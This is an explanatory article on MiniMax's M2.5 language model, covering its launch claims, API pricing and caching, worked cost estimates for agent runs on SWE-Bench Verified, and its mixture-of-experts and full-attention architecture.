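# MiniMax M2.5: its price, its 10 billion active parameters and the speed of M2.5-Lightning

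## What did MiniMax release in February 2026, and what did it promise?

MiniMax M2.5 is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate new text. People use it mainly to write code, search the web and prepare documents. The Shanghai company MiniMax released it on 12 February 2026 in two versions, M2.5 and the faster M2.5-Lightning. Much of the attention went to the price. In the launch announcement, MiniMax called M2.5 "the first frontier model where users do not need to worry about cost" (a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time). The company said it was delivering "intelligence too cheap to meter", a phrase that goes back to hopes for nuclear power in the 1950s.

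### The company and its M2 models

MiniMax dates its founding to 2022, when it began operating. Its holding company is a few months older, which is presumably why some reports give 2021. MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, five weeks before the M2.5 launch. It raised US$619 million and its shares rose 109 percent on the first day, according to AFP's *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026).

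Selling access to language models is the smaller part of MiniMax's business. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), MiniMax had revenue of $79.0 million in 2025, about two-thirds of it from its own apps, such as the video generator Hailuo AI and Talkie, where users chat with fictional characters. The remaining $26.0 million came from the Open Platform, through which developers and firms pay to use MiniMax's models in their own products, and from other enterprise services. In its draft prospectus, MiniMax reported only about 2,500 customers who had each spent at least $50 on the platform in the first nine months of 2025.

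M2.5 was the third model in a series released in quick succession. The first, M2, came out on 27 October 2025, during what Caixin's *MiniMax Unveils M2 Model to Compete on Speed and Cost* (2025) described as a fierce price war among Chinese developers. MiniMax said at the time that it built M2 because its staff wanted AI systems to take over parts of their daily work but could find no model that was good, cheap and fast at once, an "impossible triangle". The best foreign models performed well but were expensive and rather slow, while Chinese ones cost less but lagged in both performance and speed. M2 was the company's attempt at a better balance, at 8% of the price of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, and nearly twice its speed.

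M2.1 followed on 23 December 2025. MiniMax (2025) presented it as better at programming languages other than Python and more concise in its answers. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*, a page of speed and cost measurements, M2.5 arrived seven weeks after M2.1 and was the newest of the series for about five weeks, until M2.7 came out on 18 March 2026.

### Tokens, parameters and the price of a million tokens

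A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that are adjusted in training and then used to compute its answers. M2.5 stores about 229 billion of them but uses only about 10 billion at each step, through a design called a mixture of experts. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report, gives more exact figures for M2 of 229.9 billion total parameters and 9.8 billion active ones.

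Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, so a page of 750 words makes roughly 1,000 tokens. Input tokens are the text a customer sends, such as a question, instructions or a folder of code. Output tokens are the text the model writes in return. They include the reasoning it writes before its final answer, and the customer pays for that too.

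Customers usually reach such a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the provider's computers and receive the answer. The provider charges for the tokens sent and received. The list price is the price per million tokens that a company publishes for its own API, before any discount. It has two main parts, a price for input tokens and a higher one for output tokens. M2.5-Lightning's list price was $0.30 for input and $2.40 for output, or eight times as much. In the price table that the technology news site VentureBeat published at the launch, output also costs eight times as much as input for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and five times as much for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

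Output tokens cost more than input tokens because the hardware processes them less efficiently. All of a request's input is available when it arrives, so the chips can process thousands of tokens side by side. In this phase, called prefill, the chips fetch the parameters from memory and use them on many tokens at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. In the next phase, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips must fetch the active parameters again, along with stored data about all the earlier text, and they do relatively little arithmetic with what they fetch. A request with 2,000 input tokens and a 500-token answer needs roughly one pass for the input and 500 for the answer.

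Providers reduce the problem by decoding for many customers at once, so that one read from memory serves them all. An output token still occupies the machine for longer than an input token, so providers charge more for it.

MiniMax aimed M2.5 mainly at agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a file editor, reads the result and decides what to do next, until the task is done. Agents use far more tokens than conversations do because the model receives the task's history again at every step. MiniMax reported that M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens and 22.8 minutes to fix one software problem. A model writing nonstop for that long at 100 tokens per second would produce about 137,000 tokens, or 4% of the total. Almost all the rest must have been input, much of it repeated. Providers commonly bill repeated text at a lower rate, as cached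 input, and both versions of M2.5 support this.

Speed also matters more for agents than for chat. Fifty tokens per second is about 37 English words per second, several times faster than people read, so a reader gains little from doubling that rate. But an agent that takes an hour to write something at 50 tokens per second would take half an hour at 100.

### The claims at the launch

MiniMax said the two versions were "identical in capability" but differed in speed. M2.5 generated about 50 tokens per second and M2.5-Lightning about 100, which the company said was twice as fast as other frontier models. M2.5 cost half as much per token as M2.5-Lightning.

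MiniMax also said that running the model continuously for an hour would cost $1 at 100 tokens per second and $0.30 at 50. At the higher speed, the model produces 360,000 output tokens an hour, or about 270,000 words. The company added that $10,000 would keep four copies running for a year. This applies to the slower version, since four copies at $0.30 an hour cost about $10,500 a year. MiniMax repeated the claim in its annual report, but placed it directly after the price of $1 an hour, at which four copies would cost about $35,000 a year.

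MiniMax's boldest claim was that M2.5's output price was one-tenth to one-twentieth that of "Opus, Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5", the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It did not specify which version of Opus it meant, or whether the range covered both speeds of M2.5. MiniMax also claimed that fixing a software problem with M2.5 cost 10% as much as with Claude Opus 4.6. This is a separate claim from the one about output price, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use if it needs many of them to finish a task.

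The announcement led with test results, most prominently a score of 80.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, which means that M2.5 solved about 401 of the 500 problems in the set. The problems come from twelve open-source Python projects, and each is a bug report or a request for a change that the project's developers have since dealt with. The model receives the text of the report or request, together with the code as it stood before the developers' fix, and has to change the code itself. To succeed, the changed code must pass the automatic tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, as well as the tests that already passed. "Verified" refers to a check in 2024, when OpenAI had software developers remove problems with unclear descriptions or unfair tests from a larger collection.

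MiniMax ran the test on its own machines and averaged four runs. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, to supply the tools and run the loop. The company also reported that M2.5 narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6 with two other such programs, scoring 79.7% against 78.9% with Droid and 76.1% against 75.9% with OpenCode. It said M2.5 worked through the problems 37% faster than M2.1, cutting the average time from 31.3 to 22.8 minutes, close to Opus 4.6's 22.9.

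MiniMax claimed equality mostly in coding, web search and office work. Its table on the model card, the page that accompanies the downloadable model, shows M2.5 trailing on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, M2.5 scored 19.4% without tools, against 30.7% for Opus 4.6 and 37.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

MiniMax also pointed to its own use of M2.5, which it said was completing 30% of all tasks in the company and writing 80% of its newly committed code. The Decoder's *MiniMax M2.5 promises "intelligence too cheap to meter"* reported that the company's shares closed 15.7% higher after the release, but cautioned that good benchmark results may not hold up in practice.

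### Open weights and the licence

M2.5 is an open-weight model, which means MiniMax has published its parameters, also known as weights. Anyone can download them from the website Hugging Face and run the model on their own hardware. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have not published the weights of Claude Opus, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5. Publishing the weights still falls well short of full openness. *Minimax-M2.5* (2026), an entry in the European Open Source AI Index's database of what AI developers disclose, records that the weights are public but lists no training data or training code.

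The licence is a modified version of the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. MiniMax's version also requires commercial products to "prominently display 'MiniMax M2.5'" in their user interface, as quoted by VentureBeat. The European Open Source AI Index notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, has not approved this licence.

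The repository with the model's files also contains a separate "MiniMax Model License", dated 13 February 2026, in which MiniMax (2026) forbids uses including any military purpose and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. The model card's licence field names only the modified MIT licence, and it is unclear how the two licences relate. Neither requires a fee. A month later, MiniMax prohibited commercial use of M2.7 without its prior written permission.

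M2.5's licence lets other companies run the model on their own chips and sell access at any price, and researchers can measure how many tokens a given chip produces in an hour. Outsiders can therefore estimate roughly what M2.5 costs to run and compare that with what MiniMax charges. Nobody outside Anthropic, Google or OpenAI can make such measurements for the models to which MiniMax compared M2.5. A price so far below those of the Western models could come from better engineering, thinner margins, a willingness to lose money or a weaker product, and quite possibly from a mixture of these.

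## What does it cost to use M2.5?

A short question to M2.5 costs about a tenth of a cent. An agent's attempt to fix a software problem costs roughly $0.36 to $2.36, depending on the version, the date and how much of the input counts as cached.

MiniMax calculates a charge by multiplying the number of tokens of each kind by the price for that kind and adding the results. At $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, a request with 2,000 input tokens and a 500-token answer costs $0.0012, half for input and half for output. A dollar pays for more than 800 such requests. These list prices are for customers who pay as they go, but MiniMax also sells subscriptions and prepaid credits.

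### The price list and the announcement

MiniMax's launch announcement and its later price page give different input prices. In the announcement, MiniMax priced M2.5-Lightning at $0.30 for input and $2.40 for output and said that M2.5 "costs half that", which taken literally means $0.15 and $1.20. MiniMax's *Pay as You Go*, the price page as it stood in October 2026, lists M2.5 at $0.30 and $1.20, and the faster version, by then named M2.5-highspeed, at $0.60 and $2.40. The output prices match, but the input prices on the page are double those in the announcement.

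All prices here are in US dollars per million tokens:

| Version and date | Input | Output | Cached read | Cache write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5, as the announcement implied | $0.15 | $1.20 | not stated | not stated |
| M2.5, at launch and in October 2026 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.03 | $0.375 |
| M2.5-Lightning, at launch | $0.30 | $2.40 | $0.03 | $0.375 |
| M2.5-highspeed, October 2026 | $0.60 | $2.40 | $0.03 | $0.375 |

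MiniMax probably never charged $0.15 for input. *Day 0 Support*, published on launch day by Kankute, Dholakia and Jaffer of LiteLLM, a program that connects software to many companies' models and tracks the cost, lists an input price of $0.30 for both M2.5 and M2.5-Lightning. The list wrongly gives M2.5 an input limit of a million tokens, about five times the figure in MiniMax's documentation. But its prices follow the pattern of a MiniMax price page from before M2.5 came out, on which M2.1 and M2.1-lightning both cost $0.30 for input and only the output price doubled. "Half" was most likely true only of the output price, which MiniMax also used to compare M2.5 with Western models in the same paragraph of the announcement.

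The lower input price of $0.15 still spread. Atoms' *MiniMax-M2.5 Officially Released* (2026), a blog post from a company that offered M2.5 in its own product, derived it from the announcement. Atoms noticed that OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, listed $0.30, and attributed the difference to providers setting their own prices. A pricing guide from the software company Verdent also printed $0.15 in its "core price sheet". Anyone who budgeted from either source would have expected to pay half the real input price.

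The input price of M2.5-Lightning, the faster version, rose from $0.30 at launch to $0.60 by October 2026. MiniMax does not seem to have announced the increase. Its list of releases, *Models*, includes new models but no price changes. The best clue to the date is the launch of the next model, M2.7, on 18 March 2026. According to Vercel's *MiniMax M2.7 is live on AI Gateway*, the fast version of M2.7 cost twice as much as the standard one. If that was true of input as well as output, MiniMax was charging double for input to a fast version within five weeks of releasing M2.5, and it may have raised the price of M2.5-Lightning at the same time.

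The change of name does not show when the price rose. Atoms found the name "highspeed" in MiniMax's documentation on 13 February, the day after the launch, so the higher price could in principle be almost as old as the model. Resellers' lists do not establish the date either, because they can be out of date. In autumn 2026, Vercel's *MiniMax M2.5 High Speed* listed M2.5 at the new input price of $0.60 but the fast version of M2.1 still at $0.30, although MiniMax by then charged $0.60 for both.

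MiniMax's October price page lists both versions of M2.5 under "Legacy Models", and a later list of the models on MiniMax's platform omits them. Vercel planned to withdraw the faster version on 18 November 2026. Other companies can keep selling M2.5 because its weights are public. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, counted four providers, with median prices of $0.30 and $1.20, the same as MiniMax's own.

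### The dollar-an-hour claim

MiniMax quoted $1 for an hour of continuous running with M2.5-Lightning and $0.30 with M2.5, and most of that pays for output. M2.5-Lightning's 360,000 output tokens an hour cost $0.86 at $2.40 per million, and M2.5's 180,000 cost $0.22 at $1.20. That leaves a little under $0.14 an hour for input with M2.5-Lightning and a little over $0.08 with M2.5. At $0.30 per million, those amounts buy about 450,000 and 280,000 input tokens, or 1.3 and 1.6 per output token.

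If the model reads one token for each one it writes, an hour costs $0.97 at the higher speed and $0.27 at the lower, which round to MiniMax's figures. With an input price of $0.15, the slower version would cost $0.24, so the claim fits an input price of $0.30 slightly better. This is weak evidence, because MiniMax did not explain its calculation and may have just rounded up the cost of the output. Its documentation also gave a somewhat higher speed for M2.5 than the announcement did, about 60 tokens per second according to Atoms. At that speed, the output alone costs $0.26 an hour.

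MiniMax's figure of $10,000 a year for four copies applies only at the lower speed. At 100 tokens per second, the output alone would cost about $30,300 a year.

MiniMax's figures are realistic when a model generates text almost nonstop from short instructions, such as when it expands an outline into a long document. They are a poor estimate of the cost of agents, which process far more text than they generate.

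### Cached input

Most of an agent's input can be repeated text. If an agent sends 68 requests while its history grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, the average request contains about 50,000 tokens. The model therefore receives about 3.4 million tokens in total, of which only 100,000 are new.

Caching lets the provider skip most of the repeated work. While the model reads a text, the chips compute data about each token, and the model uses this data when it generates text. The provider can keep the data after the request ends. If the next request begins with the same text, the chips load the stored data and process only the rest. The match has to start at the first token, because the data for each token depends on everything before it. Caching works well for agents, since they usually add new material at the end and leave the earlier text unchanged.

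For M2.5, MiniMax charges $0.03 per million tokens for input read from the cache, a tenth of the ordinary price. Caching is automatic and needs no configuration, according to MiniMax's documentation as quoted by Verdent. When MiniMax doubled the input price of the faster version, M2.5-highspeed, it kept the cached price at $0.03, so cached input on that version costs a twentieth of the ordinary price.

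MiniMax's price page also lists a charge of $0.375 per million tokens for writing to the cache, which is a quarter more than the ordinary input price of M2.5 but well below that of M2.5-highspeed. MiniMax does not explain there which tokens incur the charge, or whether it replaces the ordinary input price or is added to it.

How much an agent saves depends on the program that runs it. If the program shortens or rewrites the history, the provider has to reprocess everything from the first changed token onward. In MiniMax's own tests on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, the program discarded the entire history whenever it passed 30% of the maximum length. That keeps the text short, but the stored data for the discarded history can't be reused.

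### The bill for one software problem

On SWE-Bench Verified, M2.5 averaged 3.52 million tokens and 22.8 minutes per problem, compared with 3.72 million tokens for M2.1. These figures allow a rough cost estimate, although MiniMax did not report how the tokens divide into input and output, or how much of the input came from the cache. A single stream of output at 100 tokens per second would produce at most 136,800 tokens in 22.8 minutes, so at least 3.38 million tokens, or 96% of the total, would be input.

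At the launch prices of M2.5-Lightning, the bill without caching is:

- input: 3.383 million tokens × $0.30 per million = $1.01
- output: 0.137 million tokens × $2.40 per million = $0.33
- total: $1.34

If 90% of the input comes from the cache, the 3.04 million cached tokens cost $0.09, the remaining 0.34 million cost $0.10 and the output still costs $0.33. The total falls to $0.52. An hour of work costs about $3.50 without caching and $1.40 with it, compared with the $1 in the announcement.

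The same calculation for the later price of the faster version, and for the slower version, gives:

| Version and prices for input and output | One problem, no caching | One problem, 90% cached | One hour, no caching | One hour, 90% cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5-Lightning at launch ($0.30, $2.40) | $1.34 | $0.52 | $3.53 | $1.37 |
| M2.5-highspeed, October 2026 ($0.60, $2.40) | $2.36 | $0.62 | $6.21 | $1.64 |
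| M2.5 ($0.30, $1.20) | $1.18 | $0.36 | $1.55 | $0.47 |

The hourly figures for the slower version assume that it needs twice as long, 45.6 minutes, to write the same text.

The higher input price raises the bill by 76% for a customer with no cached input, but by only 19% for one with 90% of the input cached. Caching also reduces the effect of the disputed price of the slower version. At $0.15 for input, one problem would cost $0.67 rather than $1.18 without caching, and $0.31 rather than $0.36 with it.

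Caching also changes whether input or output makes up most of the bill. Without caching, input accounts for 76% of the bill even at M2.5-Lightning's launch prices, when output tokens cost eight times as much as input tokens. Output becomes the larger part, at 63%, only once most of the input is cached. Verdent's guide warned that output-heavy agent work would account for most of what a customer pays, but it put the output price at eight times the input price, and the real ratio for M2.5 is four to one.

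### How much depends on the assumptions

The share of cached input matters most, and 90% is an assumption, but M2.5's context window makes it plausible. According to Atoms, MiniMax's documentation says the model can handle at most 204,800 tokens at once, input and output combined. If the agent worked through a problem in one conversation and never dropped anything, all the different text had to fit into that window. At most 6% of the 3.38 million input tokens could then be new, and at least 94% were repeated.

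The real share of cached input could be lower. Claude Code, the program MiniMax used, can summarise a long history or start helper agents with their own conversations, and both add new input. Providers also delete cached data after a while, so the model may have to read everything again after a long pause, such as a slow test run. If only half the input were cached, the bill at M2.5-Lightning's launch prices would be $0.89.

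The estimate of 136,800 output tokens is probably too high, because the model wrote nothing during the part of the 22.8 minutes that the agent spent waiting for searches and tests to finish. If it wrote for only half the time, the bill at launch prices falls to $1.20 without caching and $0.36 with 90% cached. The second figure works out at $0.95 an hour, slightly below MiniMax's $1. An agent could meet the claim at 100 tokens per second, but only with good caching and a lot of waiting. The output could instead be larger than estimated if MiniMax ran its tests on a faster setup than the one it sold, or if several helper agents wrote at the same time.

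The calculation also leaves out the charge for writing to the cache, which is $0.375 per million tokens. If this charge replaced the ordinary price of $0.30 for all the new input in the 90% case, the bill would rise from $0.52 to $0.55. If it were added to the ordinary price, the bill would be $0.65.

Artificial Analysis combines a model's prices into one figure by assuming a different mix of tokens, with 70% cached input, 20% other input and 10% output. For M2.5, that figure is $0.21 per million tokens. At that rate, 3.52 million tokens cost $0.74, about twice the $0.36 for the slower version with 90% of the input cached. Most of the difference comes from output, which makes up 10% of the tokens in this mix but at most 4% in MiniMax's tests.

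At M2.5-Lightning's launch prices, one run through all 500 problems would cost about $260 with 90% of the input cached and about $670 without caching. M2.5 solved about 401 of the problems, and customers also pay for failed attempts, so each solved problem would cost between $0.65 and $1.67.

For agents that read this much, MiniMax's yearly figure of $10,000 is too low even at 50 tokens per second. Running four of them on the slower M2.5 would cost about $16,500 a year with 90% of their input cached, and about $54,000 without caching. The $10,000 would pay for two agents all year with caching, or one agent for about nine months without it.

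## How can a model of 229 billion parameters compute with only 10 billion?

M2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, with nearly all of its parameters in small sub-networks called experts. Each layer has 256 experts but uses only eight for any one token. This cuts the arithmetic per token to about a twenty-third of what a model of the same size would need if it used all its parameters. The weights still take up as much memory, though, and the design doesn't reduce the extra computation required for long texts, where agents do most of their computing.

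### One token's path through the model

M2.5 has 62 layers with the same structure. For each token, the model first looks up a list of 3,072 numbers in a table with one row for each of the 200,064 tokens in its vocabulary. Each layer then updates this list in two steps, first attention and then the experts, adding the result of each step to the list. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software chooses the next token from the most likely ones.

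Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. In "The server crashed because it ran out of memory", attention adds information about the server to the numbers for "it". For each token, the layer computes queries, keys and values, which are shorter lists of 128 numbers. A query works like a search term, a key like a label and a value like the content filed under that label. To score every token so far, the layer multiplies the current token's query by that token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. It divides each score by the square root of 128, raises e to the power of the result and scales the resulting numbers so that they add up to 1. It then averages the tokens' values, using these numbers as weights.

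M2.5 computes 48 queries for each token in every layer but only eight keys and eight values, so six queries share each key and value. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, cuts the data the model stores about earlier tokens to a sixth.

In the second step, a small component called the router selects the experts that process the token. It holds 3,072 parameters for each of the 256 experts and uses them to compute a raw score x for each one. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns the raw score into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. The layer adds a stored correction, or bias, to each expert's sigmoid score and picks the eight experts with the highest sums. Those eight process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each weighted by its expert's sigmoid score without the bias.

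Many earlier models used a softmax function here, which makes the scores of all experts add up to 1, so one expert's score can rise only if others fall. With sigmoids, several experts can score high together, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* credits this with smoother routing during training. The biases help spread tokens across the experts. If a few experts received most of the tokens, the others would learn little, and their chips would have to wait for the chips holding the popular experts. Developers often prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training goal, but the penalty competes with the goal of predicting text. MiniMax says the biases allowed it to make the penalty much smaller.

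Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or Python, despite their name. The router chooses new experts in every layer, so one token passes through 496 of the model's 15,872 experts, and the next token may pass through a very different set.

### Counting the parameters

MiniMax publishes the dimensions of M2.5 in a configuration file, so readers can check both the 229 billion and the 10 billion figure. Each expert consists of three matrices. Two of them each turn the token's 3,072 numbers into 1,536. The expert passes one of the results through a smooth function and multiplies it by the other, and the third matrix turns the product back into 3,072 numbers. Each expert therefore has 3 × 3,072 × 1,536, or 14.16 million, parameters.

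| Part of the model | Calculation | Stored | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.16 million × 256 × 62 layers (8 × 62 in use) | 224.68 billion | 7.02 billion |
| Attention | (2 × 3,072 × 6,144 + 2 × 3,072 × 1,024) × 62 | 2.73 billion | 2.73 billion |
| Routers | 3,072 × 256 × 62 | 0.05 billion | 0.05 billion |
| Vocabulary tables | 2 × 200,064 × 3,072 | 1.23 billion | not counted |
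| Total | | 228.69 billion | 9.80 billion |

In the attention row, 6,144 is the combined length of the 48 queries, and 1,024 is the combined length of the eight keys or the eight values. The experts make up 98% of the stored parameters but only 72% of the active ones, because every token uses all of the attention parameters.

Adding the routers' biases and 0.8 million parameters that keep the numbers in a stable range brings the total to exactly 228,689,764,864. SemiAnalysis lists the same number for M2.7. For M2.5 it lists 13,880,064 more, which is exactly the number of scaling factors that the model's 8-bit format requires, one for each block of 128 by 128 weights in the experts and the attention matrices. The two models therefore almost certainly have the same number of parameters, and the M2.5 figure also counts the scaling factors. Neither total can include the three multi-token prediction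 modules in the configuration, which are extra layers for drafting several tokens ahead.

The technical report's total for M2, 229.9 billion, is 1.2 billion higher. MiniMax does not break that total down. The difference is about the combined size of the two vocabulary tables, so someone may have counted them twice, but this could be a coincidence.

The figure of 9.8 billion active parameters is correct only if you leave out the two vocabulary tables. Leaving out the first is reasonable, since the model just looks up one row of it. But to generate a token, the model multiplies by the whole second table, which has 0.61 billion parameters, so an output token uses 10.4 billion. An input token uses only 9.8 billion, because the model doesn't need to predict tokens it has already received.

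NVIDIA's software documentation for MiniMax M2 is much further off. It lists 456 billion total parameters and 45.9 billion active ones, which are the figures for MiniMax-Text-01, an older model from January 2025. Anyone who relied on them would overestimate the arithmetic per token nearly fivefold.

### Why 256 small experts?

M2 was unusually sparse for its time, meaning it used a small share of its parameters for each token. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) compared it with two other Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek V3.2 had 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, or 5.5%, and Qwen3 had 22 billion out of 235 billion, or 9.4%. M2 and M2.5 use 4.3%. Qwen3 is almost the same size as M2.5 but does more than twice as much arithmetic per token.

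Models with the same total and active parameter counts can have a few large experts or many small ones. MiniMax compared these designs in two small models, which both had 17.8 billion parameters, used 2 billion for each token and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One had 32 experts and used two at a time, while the other had 128 smaller experts and used eight. The first design allows 496 combinations of experts in each layer, and the second allows about 1.4 trillion.

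The model with the smaller experts did better on all five tests:

| Test | 32 experts, 2 in use | 128 experts, 8 in use |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.6 | 24.1 |
| HumanEval (short programming exercises) | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| KorBench (reasoning with unfamiliar rules) | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 27.4 | 27.8 |

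Only the result on MATH is large. HumanEval has 164 exercises, so a gain of 2.8 points is about five more solved, and the other three differences are under one point. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, takes the results as evidence that smaller experts can help for the same amount of computation, by an amount that depends on the task. That seems right, though the test models were about a thirteenth of M2's size and trained on less than 2% as much text. The experiment supports the choice of many small experts, but MiniMax didn't publish a comparison with a model that uses all its parameters, so we can't tell from it how much quality M2.5 loses by using 10 billion parameters at a time instead of 229 billion.

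### What the design saves

For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter it uses. That makes 2 × 9.8 billion, or roughly 20 billion operations, while a model that used all 229 billion parameters would need more than 450 billion. A request with 2,000 input tokens and a 500-token answer takes about 50 trillion operations and costs the customer about a tenth of a cent.

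Using only some of the parameters for each token also reduces the computation needed for training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, two to process the text and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. M2 trained on 29.2 trillion tokens before MiniMax taught it to follow instructions and use tools. By this rule, that training took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 if the model had used all its parameters. Attention requires further operations in both cases.

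The provider still normally keeps all 256 experts in the chips' own memory, because the router may need any of them for the next token and loading them from slower storage would take too long. MiniMax publishes the experts and attention matrices at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, so they take up 227 GB. The vocabulary tables add 2.5 GB at 16 bits, for a total of about 230 GB. Alauda's *MiniMax-M2.5 (W8A8)*, the documentation for another 8-bit version, gives the same figure. In its deployment guide, MiniMax gives 220 GB, probably because it counts in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger.

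Artificial Analysis wrote that M2 would easily fit on four H100s, NVIDIA chips with 80 GB of memory each, but it put the model at only 200 billion parameters. With the real total, the weights leave 90 GB of the 320 GB free, which is enough for short requests but tight for long ones. MiniMax recommends at least four chips with 96 GB each.

M2.5 needs as much memory as a 230-billion-parameter model but, for short texts, only as much arithmetic as a 10-billion-parameter one. This is economical only if many customers share the chips, because a single customer would occupy four expensive chips and use very little of their computing power.

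But when many customers share the chips, their tokens go to different experts. If the router chose at random, n tokens would together use an average of 256 × (1 − (1 − 8/256)^n) experts in each layer, which is 8 experts for one token, 70 for ten and 204 for fifty. With 50 customers, the chips read about 183 GB of weights to produce one token for each of them, or 3.7 GB per token. That is a third of the 11 GB they would read for a lone customer. With a model of only 10 billion parameters in total, the chips would also read 11 GB per step, but that one reading would serve all 50 customers, at 0.2 GB per token. In decoding, where reading from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic, M2.5 is therefore more expensive to run than you would expect from its active parameters. Real routers don't choose at random, so these are rough figures.

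### What "10 billion active" leaves out

The count of active parameters also leaves out arithmetic that grows with the length of the text. Comparing a token's queries with the keys of earlier tokens uses no parameters, because both sides of the multiplication are data that the model has computed. For each earlier token, a layer multiplies and adds 48 × 128 pairs of numbers to get the scores, and does the same again to average the values. Counting multiplications and additions separately, this makes 24,576 operations per layer and about 1.5 million in all 62 layers.

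A million and a half is tiny next to 20 billion, but the model has to do this for every token in the context, the text it is currently working with. At about 13,000 tokens, or some 10,000 words, attention takes as many operations as all the active parameters together. Beyond that it takes more:

| Tokens of context | Operations with parameters | Operations in attention | Stored keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
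| 1,000 | 20 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.25 GB |
| 13,000 | 20 billion | 20 billion | 3.3 GB |
| 50,000 | 20 billion | 76 billion | 12.7 GB |
| 100,000 | 20 billion | 152 billion | 25.4 GB |
| 196,608 (the maximum) | 20 billion | 300 billion | 49.9 GB |

The first three columns show the operations for processing one more token, and the last shows those for the whole text. At the maximum length in the configuration, one more token takes about 320 billion operations, as many as a model with 160 billion active parameters would need per token in a very short text.

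When M2.5 reads a whole text at once, the computation in attention grows with the square of the text's length. For 100,000 tokens, M2.5 needs about 2 quadrillion operations with its parameters and 7.6 quadrillion in attention. Doubling the length doubles the first figure and quadruples the second. MiniMax charges $0.30 per million input tokens whatever the text's length, so it does far more computation for the same price when the input is long and none of it comes from the cache.

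The last column of the table shows the size of the KV cache, where the model keeps the keys and values of all the tokens so far to avoid computing them again for each new token. For each token, each of the 62 layers stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers, which makes 126,976 numbers, or 254 kB at 16 bits each. A page of 750 words takes up about 4 kB as plain text and about 250 MB in the KV cache. With 48 keys and 48 values per layer instead of eight of each, the page would take up 1.5 GB. Operators can halve the cache by storing it at 8 bits, with some loss of precision.

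MiniMax's deployment guide allows 240 GB for a million tokens of KV cache, which agrees with this calculation if the company is again counting in binary gigabytes. According to the guide, four chips with 96 GB each have room for 400,000 tokens, enough for two requests at the maximum length or 40 requests of 10,000 tokens. Eight chips with 144 GB each have room for up to 3 million tokens. The larger setup has three times the memory but can hold more than seven times as much text, because the weights take up the same space in both.

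The chips also have to read the KV cache for every token they generate. At about 39,000 tokens, one customer's cache is as large as the active parameters stored at 8 bits. Customers can share the weights, but each generally has their own cache. With 50 agents at 50,000 tokens of context each, the chips would read about 635 GB of keys and values at each step, compared with the 183 GB of weights. So for MiniMax's main use, the number of active parameters is a poor guide to the running cost, and the attention design matters at least as much.

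This also explains the low price of cached input. When MiniMax reuses 50,000 tokens, it skips all the arithmetic for them, but it still has to store 12.7 GB of cached data between requests, move it back to the chips and read it for each new token.

### M2.5 does not use Lightning Attention

Some kinds of attention need less computation than the ordinary kind, and according to several descriptions, M2.5 uses one of them. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview* (2026) describes the model as a mixture of experts "with Lightning Attention". The cloud company Vultr says that M2.5 combines Lightning Attention with ordinary attention, and gives this as one reason it handles long texts efficiently.

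Both are wrong. The configuration file lists the same type of attention for all 62 layers. SemiAnalysis and Alauda identify that type as full attention, which compares every token's queries with the keys of all the tokens before it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* says the same.

The mistake probably comes from MiniMax-Text-01, which MiniMax introduced in a paper whose title includes "Lightning Attention", according to Hugging Face's *MiniMax*. Lightning Attention is a form of linear attention, in which a layer keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of the keys and values of every token. Each additional token therefore takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. Text-01 used Lightning Attention in most of its layers and full attention in the rest. The name M2.5-Lightning, which refers to speed, can only have added to the confusion.

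### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax had built a large model with an attention method that needs less computation, but switched to full attention for the M2 series, which was meant to handle long texts routinely. The decision surprised many developers, and MiniMax (2025) explained it in a blog post three days after releasing M2. The company did not dispute that full attention wastes computing power, but said that it could not find a more efficient method that was reliably as good, and that it had trouble even measuring the difference.

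MiniMax's experience with Text-01 was the main reason. On the standard tests of the time, the hybrid looked as good as a model with full attention. At a larger scale, it was clearly weaker at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information to reach an answer. MiniMax developed a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed. But the company did not know whether the test would still predict real performance in a larger model, or what other weaknesses it had missed. Finding out would have taken a great deal of the computing power that more efficient attention is meant to save.

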